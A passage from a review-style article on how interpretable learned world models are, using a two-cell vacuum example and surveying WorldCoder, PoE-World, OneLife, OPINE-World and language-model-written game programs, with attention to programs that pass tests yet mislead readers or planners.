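# Interpretability of learned world models: code, causal graphs, language-model calls and neural networks

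## What a world model is and what it means to understand one

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen in an environment after an action. Given the positions of the pieces on a board and a move, or a robot's sensor readings and a command to its arm, it returns a description of what comes next. Engineers build world models so that a robot or a game-playing program can try out actions on the model before taking one in the real environment, where mistakes have worse consequences. The idea dates back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things use "working models" of the physical world in their minds.

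A world model can be a program of a page or two, a graph of causes and effects, a language model that answers a question at every step, or a neural network trained on images. Its interpretability is how well a person can understand which rules it contains, what it will predict, and where it goes wrong. Researchers tend to assume that people can understand the programs and graphs but not the networks, though they have repeated this assumption much more often than they have tested it.

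### The definition, and a planner at work

People use the term loosely. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is or what it should predict. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has a narrower and more exact sense, which Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write as a function:

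$$\hat{s}_{t+1},\ \hat{r}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Here *s* is the state, a description of the environment at one moment, and *a* is the action. The function *f*, with adjustable parameters θ, returns a predicted next state and a predicted reward, a number that scores how good the step was. Hats mark predictions. If the environment involves chance, the model returns probabilities over next states. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, the model also has to infer the state from what the agent has seen and done so far.

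*General agents contain world models* (2025) likewise defines a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition function, the rule that takes it from one state to the next. A network that encodes only where things are now does not meet this definition. The paper proves that if an agent is good enough at reaching a range of goals, an algorithm can recover an approximate transition function from its choices of action alone. So a system may contain a world model even if nobody built one as a separate part.

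Unlike an ordinary simulator, a learned world model gets its rules from data. The programmers of a flight simulator know the equations of flight and write them into the code. A learned model's rules usually come from recorded transitions (a state, an action and the state that followed), though a language model may also draw on a game's rulebook or its training text. Someone has to inspect rules obtained this way before anyone can vouch for them.

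Most of what follows uses one small example, a textbook toy called the vacuum world. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) uses it to introduce its method. A robot cleaner stands in one of two cells. Three variables describe the state: the robot's position, whether cell 1 is clean, and whether cell 2 is clean. The robot has three actions, Left, Right and Suck. The paper leaves the reward to the user, and here it is 1 when Suck turns a dirty cell clean and 0 otherwise. Each variable has two values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. With 3 actions, that gives 24 transitions, which all fit in a table. "1DC" means that the robot is in cell 1, cell 1 is dirty and cell 2 is clean.

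| State | Left | Right | Suck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1DD | 1DD | 2DD | 1CD, reward 1 |
| 1DC | 1DC | 2DC | 1CC, reward 1 |
| 1CD | 1CD | 2CD | 1CD |
| 1CC | 1CC | 2CC | 1CC |
| 2DD | 1DD | 2DD | 2DC, reward 1 |
| 2DC | 1DC | 2DC | 2DC |
| 2CD | 1CD | 2CD | 2CC, reward 1 |
| 2CC | 1CC | 2CC | 2CC |

A planner is the procedure that searches through a world model's predictions for a good action. Starting from 1DD and looking three steps ahead, it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 action sequences to try. For each one it calls the model three times, feeding every predicted state back in as the next input, and adds up the predicted rewards. Such a chain of predictions is a rollout; Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, keeps the word "trajectory" for a sequence that the real environment produced. "Suck, Right, Suck" scores 2 and no other sequence scores more than 1, so the planner picks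 it. In general the planner looks for the actions with the highest expected return,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}\right]$$

where *H* is the number of steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the expectation averages over chance.

### One small world in four forms

As a code world model, the vacuum world takes about a dozen lines of Python:

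```python
def step(position, clean1, clean2, action):
    reward = 0
    if action == "Left":
        position = 1
    elif action == "Right":
        position = 2
    elif action == "Suck":
        if position == 1 and not clean1:
            clean1, reward = True, 1
        elif position == 2 and not clean2:
            clean2, reward = True, 1
    return position, clean1, clean2, reward
```

Suppose that a language model wrote this program from a record of transitions in which the robot never tried to suck in cell 1 when that cell was already clean. It could easily leave out the words "and not clean1", because the program would still predict every recorded transition correctly. The faulty program errs on 2 of the 24 transitions, and only in the reward. But from 1DD, the planner now chooses "Suck, Suck, Suck", because its predicted return is 3 and the correct plan's is 2. The robot stays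 in cell 1 sucking at a clean floor, earns 1, and leaves cell 2 dirty. The model is right on 92 percent of the transitions, yet it leads to a bad plan because the planner searches for the highest predicted return, and here that return comes from rewards the model overestimates.

The same world drawn as a causal graph has the present variables on one side, the next ones on the other, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another:

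```
position, action                  →  next position
position, action, clean1          →  next clean1
position, action, clean2          →  next clean2
position, action, clean1, clean2  →  reward
```

That makes 12 arrows out of a possible 16, and the four missing ones are informative. For example, there is no arrow from clean2 to next clean1, which means that dirt in one cell has no effect on the other. To find the arrows, Yu and colleagues run a statistical test on recorded transitions and keep an arrow only if the output still depends on that input when all the other inputs are held fixed. On the gappy record described above, the test would drop the arrow from clean1 to reward, and a reader might well notice that it was missing. An arrow doesn't show *how* one variable affects another. A function fitted for each output (a "structural equation") describes that, and it may itself be a small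 neural network.

A language-model simulator prompts a language model at each step instead of running a file of rules. The planner's software sends a prompt such as "The robot is in cell 1. Both cells are dirty. It sucks. Describe the next state and the reward," and the language model might reply, "The robot is in cell 1. Cell 1 is now clean, cell 2 is still dirty. Reward: 1." Every input and output is in plain English, but the rule that connects them is somewhere in billions of weights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, sort the field by whether the language model computes the transition function itself or only writes code that computes it. They rate code as verifiable and reusable, though each environment needs a new program, and prompting as quick to adapt but prone to making things up.

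A neural world model can be tiny too. Write *p* = 0 for cell 1 and *p* = 1 for cell 2, let *c1* and *c2* be 1 for a clean cell, and let *R* and *S* be 1 when the action is Right or Suck. Three hidden units are enough:

```
h1 = max(0, p + S - 1)
h2 = max(0, S - p - c1)
h3 = max(0, p + S - c2 - 1)

next p  = R + h1
next c1 = c1 + h2
next c2 = c2 + h3
reward  = h2 + h3
```

A reader can check by hand that this network is right in all 24 cases and can say what its units stand for. For example, *h2* is 1 exactly when the robot sucks up dirt in cell 1. The network is about as readable as the program, but a person picked its weights, whereas training selects weights only for their fit to the data. An ordinary layout with six inputs, eight hidden units and four outputs has 92 adjustable numbers. Many different settings of those numbers give the same correct answers, and in most of them no unit has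 a particular meaning.

Larger neural world models usually lose the names of the variables as well. They compress an image into a vector and predict the next vector. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 system, as Zidan and colleagues describe it, turns a frame of 64 × 64 pixels into 32 unlabelled numbers. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go and chess at a superhuman level, never turns its predictions back into a picture of the board. Researchers can train a probe, a small second model that predicts a known quantity from the activations, but then they have to understand the probe as well.

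With 24 transitions, none of this matters much, because a reader can ignore the model's insides and check every answer against the table. Checking every answer soon becomes impractical as the row grows. A row of *n* cells has *n* × 2ⁿ states, so ten cells give 10,240 states and 30,720 transitions, which would take about 85 hours to check at ten seconds each. In an exercise from Linköping University's *Automated Planning* (2022), three robots with five charge levels each clean a 5 × 5 floor. This world has 2²⁵ × 25³ × 5³ states, or about 66 trillion, and a computer that generates one every microsecond would need about two years to list them.

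The program, by contrast, barely grows. If a list replaces the two cleanliness variables and Left subtracts 1 from the position, about a dozen lines will handle a row of any length. Readable world models are useful in practice because a person can reason from the rules to situations that nobody will ever list. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give much the same reason for wanting interpretability, which is that it helps where nobody can write down every way a system might fail. They point out that people don't need explanations from a machine that sorts letters by postal code.

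### What "interpretable" can mean

Whether the dozen-line program is interpretable depends on the definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) complains that many authors call their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The program and the three-unit network are both simulatable, but no language model is. A large model may still need little work for a single prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes, for example, but each prediction follows only one path from root to leaf. Similarly, a long program for a complicated game may run only a few of its lines at each step. Lipton concludes that no family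 of models is interpretable by nature, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The variable `clean1` has one, and so does *h2*, but Ha and Schmidhuber's 32 numbers do not. Even a part with an obvious meaning can mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. The arrows of a causal graph can mislead in the same way, because they depend on which variables someone chose to record.

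Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but nobody can prove this for deep networks. Code world models also have little algorithmic transparency. A person can read the finished program, but an opaque network wrote it and may write a different one on a second try.

The alternative to a transparent model is an opaque one with an explanation added afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this practice. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it could replace the model, so any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but misdescribe how it works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American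 courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history in the data. ProPublica's model would then be reproducing the scores but calculating them differently.

Rudin also calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the results led to better data and better predictions. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) are less confident. They say in *Interpretable machine learning* that constraining a model's form can reduce its predictive accuracy when the data are complex. For world models,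 much of this depends on who or what supplies the variables. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from structured data with meaningful features, and a vacuum world described by three named variables fits that description. But if the same two cells are seen through a camera, the data are pixels, and someone or something must first turn them into variables such as `clean1`.

### Readable, accurate, faithful

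Discussions of interpretable world models often conflate three properties: whether a person can read the model, how closely its predictions match the real environment (accuracy), and how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output (faithfulness). Murdoch and colleagues distinguish the last two as "predictive accuracy" and "descriptive accuracy", and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) still bases its evaluation scheme on that distinction.

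The faulty vacuum program is readable but wrong, and the same thing happens outside toy examples. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) reports tests on a simulated two-link arm whose state includes both the joint angles and the fingertip's position. With all three language models tried, every baseline system for writing code world models produced a program that moved the fingertip directly across the plane, as though no arm were attached. A person can read such a program in a minute, but its physics is false. Conversely, a trained network with 92 weights that no one can interpret may predict all 24 vacuum transitions correctly.

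Faithfulness is harder to assess, and people often mistake plausibility for it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users do better with these explanations because highlighted punctuation reveals an error, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor improved human performance is evidence of faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since nearly every explanation would fail a strict standard.

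Jacovi and Goldberg disagree with Rudin on one point that matters for code and graphs. Rudin holds that an inherently interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise". For example, researchers once thought attention weights in language models were inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this. For a code world model, Rudin seems right up to a point, because the computer executes the same lines that the reader reads. But it ignores the comments, and the variable names are only labels. A comment above the faulty line could read "no reward if the cell is already clean" and the program would still give the reward. A language model's summary of the code isn't guaranteed to be faithful either. For explanations of networks, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding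 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only assess it through proxies, whose results vary across tasks and models.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to test whether people understand a model. In the most demanding, experts perform the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses or, for a world model, engineers looking for the fault that sent a robot the wrong way. A less demanding way gives lay people simplified tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person must say what change to the input would change the output. The least demanding way involves no people and relies on a proxy, such as the depth of a tree or, for a world model, the length of a program or the number of arrows in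 a graph. Doshi-Velez and Kim think a proxy is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that class of model.

Forward simulation measures simulatability as the share of new inputs on which a person who has studied the model correctly predicts its output. A prediction is correct if it matches what the *model* would return. For the faulty program, given the state 1CD and the action Suck, the correct prediction is a reward of 1, although the real robot would get no reward. A person who relies on common sense about vacuum cleaners will get this wrong, but would do well on a fault-free program. A study that tests people only on cases where the model is right may therefore measure what they already knew about the world.

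Few researchers test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI but could identify only 128 that had done so. Their search covered titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some studies, but even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7 percent. One reason they encountered for skipping the test was that a method explainable by design didn't need it. Similarly, the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) remarks in passing that code-based approaches yield "interpretable, composable, and verifiable world models". These models may be verifiable, since anyone can run the code against recorded transitions, but whether they are interpretable also depends on the reader.

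Four questions keep these matters apart, and anyone can ask them of any world model.

1. What can a person read? In the program it is the whole rule, in the graph it is which variables matter, in the language-model simulator it is the inputs and outputs, and in a trained network it may be nothing without further tools.

2. Can a reader predict the model's output on a new input, including inputs where the model is wrong?

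3. Can a reader find a wrong or missing rule? The faulty vacuum program gives itself away, because one branch of Suck checks for dirt and the other doesn't. A rule that is missing altogether is harder. If the real robot has a battery that runs down, no line of the program looks odd, and only knowledge of the robot or a comparison with fresh transitions will expose the gap.

4. Can somebody correct the model without side effects? Restoring "and not clean1" to the program changes 2 transitions and leaves the other 22 as they were. An extra sentence in a language model's prompt may or may not have the intended effect, and may disturb answers that were right before. Retraining the network on the 2 bad transitions can shift all 92 weights, so whoever does it has to check the other 22 again.

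## WorldCoder and PoE-World: games modelled as Python programs

The vacuum cleaner's program is short partly because someone had already reduced its world to three named variables. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had a language model write such programs for small puzzle games from a record of play and a goal stated in English. Their agent also starts with named variables, because it receives each game as a list of objects, each with a name, a position and sometimes further fields, such as a door's colour and whether it is locked. The games are deterministic, and the agent sees their full state.

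### Write, check, repair

WorldCoder alternates between playing and programming.

1. The agent takes at least ten exploratory actions and stores every transition with its reward.
2. GPT-4 reads seven transitions sampled from this record and writes a Python function that returns the next state. In answer to a second prompt it writes a function that returns the reward and a flag for reaching the goal.
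3. WorldCoder runs both functions on every stored transition. GPT-4 then gets the program back along with some of the transitions it got wrong, and revises it.
4. Once the program fits the record, a planner searches its predictions for a route to the goal, and the agent acts on the result. About one action in twenty is random.
5. Each action adds a transition to the record. If the program mispredicts it, the loop goes back to step 3.

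The check in step 3 is the acceptance test. Leaving out the flag, it requires that for every stored transition (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*)

$$\hat{T}(s,a)=s' \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{R}(s,a,s')=r$$

where the hats mark the two learned functions.

First drafts of complex programs rarely pass, and revising a draft may make it worse, so the system has to choose which draft to revise next. Tang and colleagues treat this like choosing among slot machines, with one machine per draft. If a draft explains a fraction *h* of the record, the system's initial estimate of its chance of yielding a perfect revision is a Beta(1 + 5*h*, 1 + 5(1 − *h*)) distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. The system draws a random number from each draft's distribution and revises the draft with the highest number. A draft that explains 60 percent of the record starts at Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57, and a draft that explains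 half starts at Beta(3.5, 3.5), with a mean of 0.5. One failed revision moves the better draft to Beta(4, 4), which also has a mean of 0.5.

GIF-MCTS, which Nicola Dainese and colleagues published the same year, makes this choice with Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method best known from Go programs. It learns from a fixed set of transitions instead of collecting new ones, a setting that Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) call offline in *Tycho*.

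WorldCoder stops after 50 revisions and keeps the best draft, so the program in use may not match everything the agent has seen.

### Rules that the planner needed

A program can fit the record perfectly and be no use to a planner. If the agent has never earned a reward, a program in which nothing ever earns one will pass. WorldCoder therefore adds a second condition, "optimism under uncertainty". Starting from the episode's first state, the program must allow at least one sequence of actions that ends in a positive reward:

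$$\exists\, a_1,\dots,a_\ell:\quad \hat{s}_i=\hat{T}(\hat{s}_{i-1},a_i)\ \text{ for each } i,\quad \hat{R}(\hat{s}_{\ell-1},a_\ell,\hat{s}_\ell)>0$$

If there is no such plan, GPT-4 has to rewrite the program until there is one, which means inventing rules that nobody has observed.

Tang and colleagues print the successive drafts for one level of MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. At first only turning had any effect, so the first draft covered nothing else. To make a plan possible, GPT-4 then invented a rule for walking forward, and the agent tried to walk through the locked door. After that was corrected, GPT-4 wrote a rule that the agent picks things up by standing on them. The agent tried to step onto the key and couldn't, so the next draft let it pick up an object in the square ahead. Later it tried to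 pick up the box while still holding the key, and GPT-4 added a rule against that. The whole process took no more than 100 actions. Without the optimism condition, WorldCoder failed on this level, and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, had not solved it after 300 million steps.

This is an efficient way to explore, but it makes the program harder to trust. Some lines summarise what happened, while others were added to make a plan possible, and both kinds look the same in the code.

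### What a reader finds in the code

The cleanest program is the one for Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Its transition function works out which square the player would enter. If that square is a wall, the player doesn't move. If it holds a box, the program checks the next square in the same direction, and if there is a wall or a second box there, neither the player nor the first box moves. A reader can see from this that the player can never push two boxes at once, and can work out that a box in a corner is stuck for good, although the program has no rule about corners.

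The final program for the key-and-box level repays slower reading. When the agent toggles a door, the program opens it if this condition holds:

```python
doors_in_next_position[0].color == agent.carrying.color
```

The door's colour must match the colour of whatever the agent is carrying. The program never checks that the carried object is a key, so a yellow ball would open a yellow door. An earlier draft included this check, but it was lost in a later revision. The line also stops Python with an error when the agent is carrying nothing, because there is no object whose colour can be read. The missing check doesn't matter in this level, because the key is the only object the agent can reach until the door opens. As with the faulty vacuum program, a person reading the code can still catch a mistake that no recorded transition exposes.

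Names and comments in the code can lead a reader to think the program has a rule that it doesn't have. According to its name and a comment, another function in the same program checks for walls and doors between the agent and an object. Its loop runs as many times as the smaller of the horizontal and vertical distances, and for the adjacent square that it examines, one of those distances is always 0. The loop therefore never runs, and the function always returns "true".

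Tang and colleagues also prove that, with the optimism condition, the agent finds a correct model within |*S*| × (*K* + 1) actions, where |*S*| is the number of states and *K* is the largest number of transitions that don't follow from one another. This is because each optimistic plan either reaches the goal or runs into a misprediction within |*S*| steps, and each misprediction adds something the record didn't already imply. But "correct" here means that the model got the agent to the goal, so the door program counts as correct despite the yellow ball.

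### Language-model calls per task

To complete a new task in a familiar game, WorldCoder needs at most one language-model call, to write a reward function for the new goal. ReAct, which prompts a language model to reason before each move, needs a call at every step, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the length of the task. The difference is larger if a language model also has to simulate the game for planning. The vacuum planner needed 27 × 3 = 81 predictions before the robot's first move. A program makes these with almost no compute, whereas a language-model simulator would need 81 queries.

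On Sokoban, WorldCoder built its model from the first 50 actions, using about 400,000 tokens, which cost $15. The program carried over to levels with more boxes, although the planner failed on those with five or more. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4 had an advantage because its training text very probably described the rules of Sokoban, which dates from 1982. ReAct had the same advantage but solved only 15 percent of basic levels.

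The low count matters for interpretability as well as cost. Once WorldCoder has learned a game, it computes predictions using only the readable code it has written.

### PoE-World: hundreds of small programs

A single program gets harder to write as the game gets more complicated. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead have GPT-4o write hundreds of small programs, each about one type of object, and combine their predictions. The name stands for "product of programmatic experts", where each small program is an expert. One program printed in the paper sets the player's horizontal velocity to −1 if the action is "do nothing" and the player is touching a conveyor belt.

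GPT-4o writes these as ordinary code that sets a definite value. The system converts that value into a probability distribution with a peak at the value and a little probability everywhere else. If a program's condition doesn't hold, its distribution is flat and has no influence on the result. The system then multiplies the distributions together:

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t})\ \propto\ \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}$$

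Here *o* is an observation (the list of objects on the screen), *p*ᵢ is the distribution from program *i*, and θᵢ is that program's weight. The programs take the whole history as input because one Atari frame doesn't show everything that matters, such as how long the player has been falling. The system does this calculation separately for each property of each object and scales the results so they add up to 1.

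Suppose the belt program has a weight of 2, and a second program, invented for this example, has a weight of 1 and sets the velocity to 0 whenever the action is "do nothing". When the player stands on a belt and does nothing, the two programs predict different velocities. Let each program assign a probability of 0.8 to the velocity it predicts and 0.1 to each of the other two possible values.

| Horizontal velocity | Belt program, squared | Stand-still program | Product | Probability |
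|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 11% |
| +1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1% |

With equal weights, −1 and 0 would tie at 47 percent each. The system searches for weights that make the recorded frames as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. It then deletes every program whose weight is below 0.01.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tried this on two Atari games, Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and on a rearranged version of each. The system started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, which in *Montezuma's Revenge* earned no reward. It learned from a list of objects rather than from pixels. Software called OCAtari supplied the objects by reading the console's memory. The researchers had to patch OCAtari by hand for each game, so they tested only two. In the table, a Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's in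 a game to 21, and a score of 100 in *Montezuma's Revenge* means that the player reached the first key.

| Agent | Pong | Pong, rearranged | Montezuma | Montezuma, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with PoE-World's planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
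| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned the most from little data, but it still lost at Pong by about 21 points to 9. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, its planner reached the key in 5 of 9 tries in a separate count. On random frames of that game, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for WorldCoder.

### Reading 4,000 lines with weights

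PoE-World's model of *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder's. WorldCoder's program lets the player fly around the room and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. Anyone who has played the game could find those mistakes in a few minutes. PoE-World's model gets platforms and ladders right, but it contains about 400 programs of roughly ten lines each, and checking them all would take most people a day or more.

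Predicting one output takes less work than that, because the reader needs only the programs that concern the property in question and whose conditions hold at that moment, usually a small part of the total. The reader still has to multiply their distributions, though, and the weights are hard to interpret. Adding an exact copy of the stand-still program, also with a weight of 1, to the example above makes the products for −1 and 0 both 0.0064. The belt program then no longer prevails, although its text and weight haven't changed. Refitting could restore the old prediction by giving each copy a weight of 0.5, but then each would look half as important as the rule is. Lipton's warning about the coefficients in a flu model applies here too.

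Missing rules, however, are easier to find in a set of programs than in a single one. If no program covers a situation, the combined distribution is flat, which makes the gap visible in the output. In WorldCoder's programs, an unforeseen action usually leaves the state unchanged, which looks like a real prediction.

Someone correcting the model can delete a false program in seconds, but the system fitted the other programs' weights with that program in place, and refitting can change any of them.

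The model also contains "hard constraints" that rule out impossible scenes. According to the comment on one of them, the player's feet must align with the top of the platform. But the formula allows any scene that satisfies at least one of the constraints, because bodies and platforms sometimes overlap in Atari games. So "must" is too strong, and a reader can't tell this from the constraint's own code. Without the constraints, the planner reached the key in 2 of 9 tries instead of 5, although prediction accuracy barely changed.

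### A world with chance in it

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game in which zombies and skeletons move partly at random. Its system, OneLife, learns from a single episode with no rewards. Its small programs, called laws, each have a precondition and an effect. OneLife combines them with the same kind of weighted product, but each transition affects only the weights of the laws that applied to it.

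To test the model, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with illegal ones, such as a state in which a cow has teleported, for a total of 7 to 11 candidates. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7 percent of the time, against 8.5 percent for random guessing and 0 percent for WorldCoder, which assumes that nothing happens by chance. On a measure that gives partial credit for ranking the true state near the top, OneLife beat its main baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios. That baseline applies PoE-World's method of fitting weights to OneLife's own laws. It is not the full PoE-World system, whose prompts for writing programs are specific to Atari. The baseline ranked the true state first 10.8 percent of the time, and leaving the weights unfitted did better, at 13.0 percent.

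So OneLife is better than the other methods at picking the true state, though none of them does it well. It also chose the better of two plans in all three planning tests, a result that random guessing would produce one time in eight.

The laws that Khan and colleagues print are easy to follow, but some are plainly wrong. One restores a point of the player's health whenever it is below a maximum of 20, but Crafter caps health at 9, so under this law a player at full health would keep gaining health. Two others contradict each other, because one makes every skeleton move at random while the other makes every nearby skeleton stay still. A comment limits the second law to skeletons that aren't "otherwise engaged", but the code applies it to all nearby skeletons. Which law prevails depends on their weights, which aren't printed with the laws.

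### Games with no named variables

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) drops the assumption that the objects are given. It is tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar small games in which the player sees only the screen and has to work out the objects, the controls and the goal. OPINE-World keeps WorldCoder's loop and adds notes in English on what might be happening, code that extracts objects from the screen, and a tally of how each type of object has responded to each action. The agent uses the tally to favour actions it has tried too little.

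The benchmark's score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need. OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5 to 78.4 percent and GPT-5.5's from 0.5 to 84.3 percent. It completed 20 of the 25 public games with Opus and 21 with GPT-5.5. Without the tally, the Opus score fell to 58.2 percent. Code world models no longer depend on hand-made variables, at least in discrete games without randomness.

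In a closer study of one game, the programs averaged about 1,000 lines and 61 functions, and predicted 84 percent of unseen transitions exactly. When Courtis and colleagues required all the rules to go into one large function, accuracy averaged 73 percent. That difference could be due to chance, because there were five runs of each kind and the results varied widely.

Their repair experiment bears on whether somebody can correct a model without side effects. They changed one rule of the game, the direction in which doors slide, and had Claude update the program. In OPINE-World's usual style, the update changed 4.8 lines on average, less than 1 percent of the program, and improved predictions on unseen transitions of the altered game. In the single-function style, it changed 314 lines, or 46 percent. When they instead changed the speed of the game's timer, a rule that affects the whole game,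 the averages were 100 lines in the usual style and 164 in the single-function style, a difference that chance could explain. A local fix therefore stays local only if the program's structure suits it. Claude made these repairs, and a person might find different ones easy.

Guesses and observations look alike in code, and the English notes help readers tell them apart. One OPINE-World note records that a gate switches position each time something presses its plate, along with the two moves that showed this and the earlier explanation they refuted. The notes are still a language model's description of the program, and the replay check covers only the code.

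This reach is expensive because a language model stays involved throughout play, choosing actions and proposing experiments, whereas WorldCoder needs only a single call per task. A game can use up to 2 billion tokens. Lehmann and colleagues put the list price of OPINE-World's Opus run at $12,400 to $15,200, against $6,510 for their own system, in which the program is optional. Because the language model chooses the actions, someone who reads the program can learn what the world model predicts but much less about what the agent will do.

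### Claims about readers

None of these four papers tests whether people can understand the programs. Tang and colleagues call their Sokoban code "human-understandable", on the grounds that people design programming languages to be readable. Khan and colleagues say that one aim of the field is models that people can interpret, edit and verify, but they measure only predictions and plans. Piriyakulkij and colleagues state in a checklist that their work involved no research with human subjects. Courtis and colleagues count branches and levels of nesting. These counts are proxies for how hard code is to understand, and their validity depends on the studies of code comprehension behind them.

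An easy first test would be to show people the program for the key-and-box level, tell them that the agent is holding a yellow ball in front of a locked yellow door, and ask what the program predicts if the agent toggles the door. People who follow the code will answer that the door opens, while those who rely on what they know about doors will answer that it stays locked.

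## A game program that passed its tests and still lost

WorldCoder worked out the rules of its games by playing them. Most board and card games come with written rules, and a language model can start from those instead. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn the rules of ten games into Python programs for a planner to search. They created four of the games so that no code for them existed online. Readers of these programs can check them against a rulebook, which readers of WorldCoder's programs didn't have.

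### From a rulebook to a program

Gemini received the rules and a record of five matches played with random moves. As in WorldCoder, the system checked the program against each recorded transition and sent failures back for revision, up to 500 times. It also checked the program's list of legal moves. Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to look ahead, running 1,000 simulations per move. In nine of the ten games, this combination played at least as well as Gemini choosing moves directly.

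To check whether the programs had merely fitted the five recorded matches, Lehrach and colleagues tested them on 10,000 new transitions from a mixture of random and competent play. In the five games where both players see everything, the programs predicted at least 99.9 percent of transitions correctly. The other five games involve hidden information, such as an opponent's cards.

| Game | Tests from the recorded games | New transitions |
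|---|---|---|
| Quadranto | 100% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% |
| Hand of War | 100% | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | 78% | 75% |

How much the last 2 percent matters depends on where the mistakes occur. When the planner went first in Hand of War, a card game invented for the study, it lost by 57 games to 33 to an opponent that played at random. The transition program may not be the only cause, because the planner also relied on a program that guesses the hidden cards, which was wrong in 6 percent of new cases.

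### A tie-break at move 100

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, asked whether a program that passes such a test is good enough to plan with. Early results suggested that it was. A tic-tac-toe program that passed was right on all 16,167 transitions that can occur in the game. In Connect Four, every rule change that a planner could exploit to much effect also decided at least 12 percent of random games, so a modest number of random games would expose a program that lacked the change. To make the test fail, Aguilar Martín needed a rule that matters in good play but hardly ever comes up in random play.

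The altered game is based on one that Lehrach and colleagues invented, a small chess variant on a 5 × 5 board in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. In Aguilar Martín's version, a game still going after 100 moves, counting both players' moves, is a draw. The altered game adds a tie-break, so the player with more pieces at move 100 wins.

A program for this game has to supply five functions:

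```
initial_state()              →  the starting position
legal_actions(state)         →  the moves allowed
apply_action(state, action)  →  the next position
is_terminal(state)           →  whether the game is over
returns(state)               →  each player's result
```

The game stops at move 100 with or without the tie-break, so only the last function needs to change. The acceptance test covers every transition in about 40 random games. The examples for the language model, which is from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, come from the same games.

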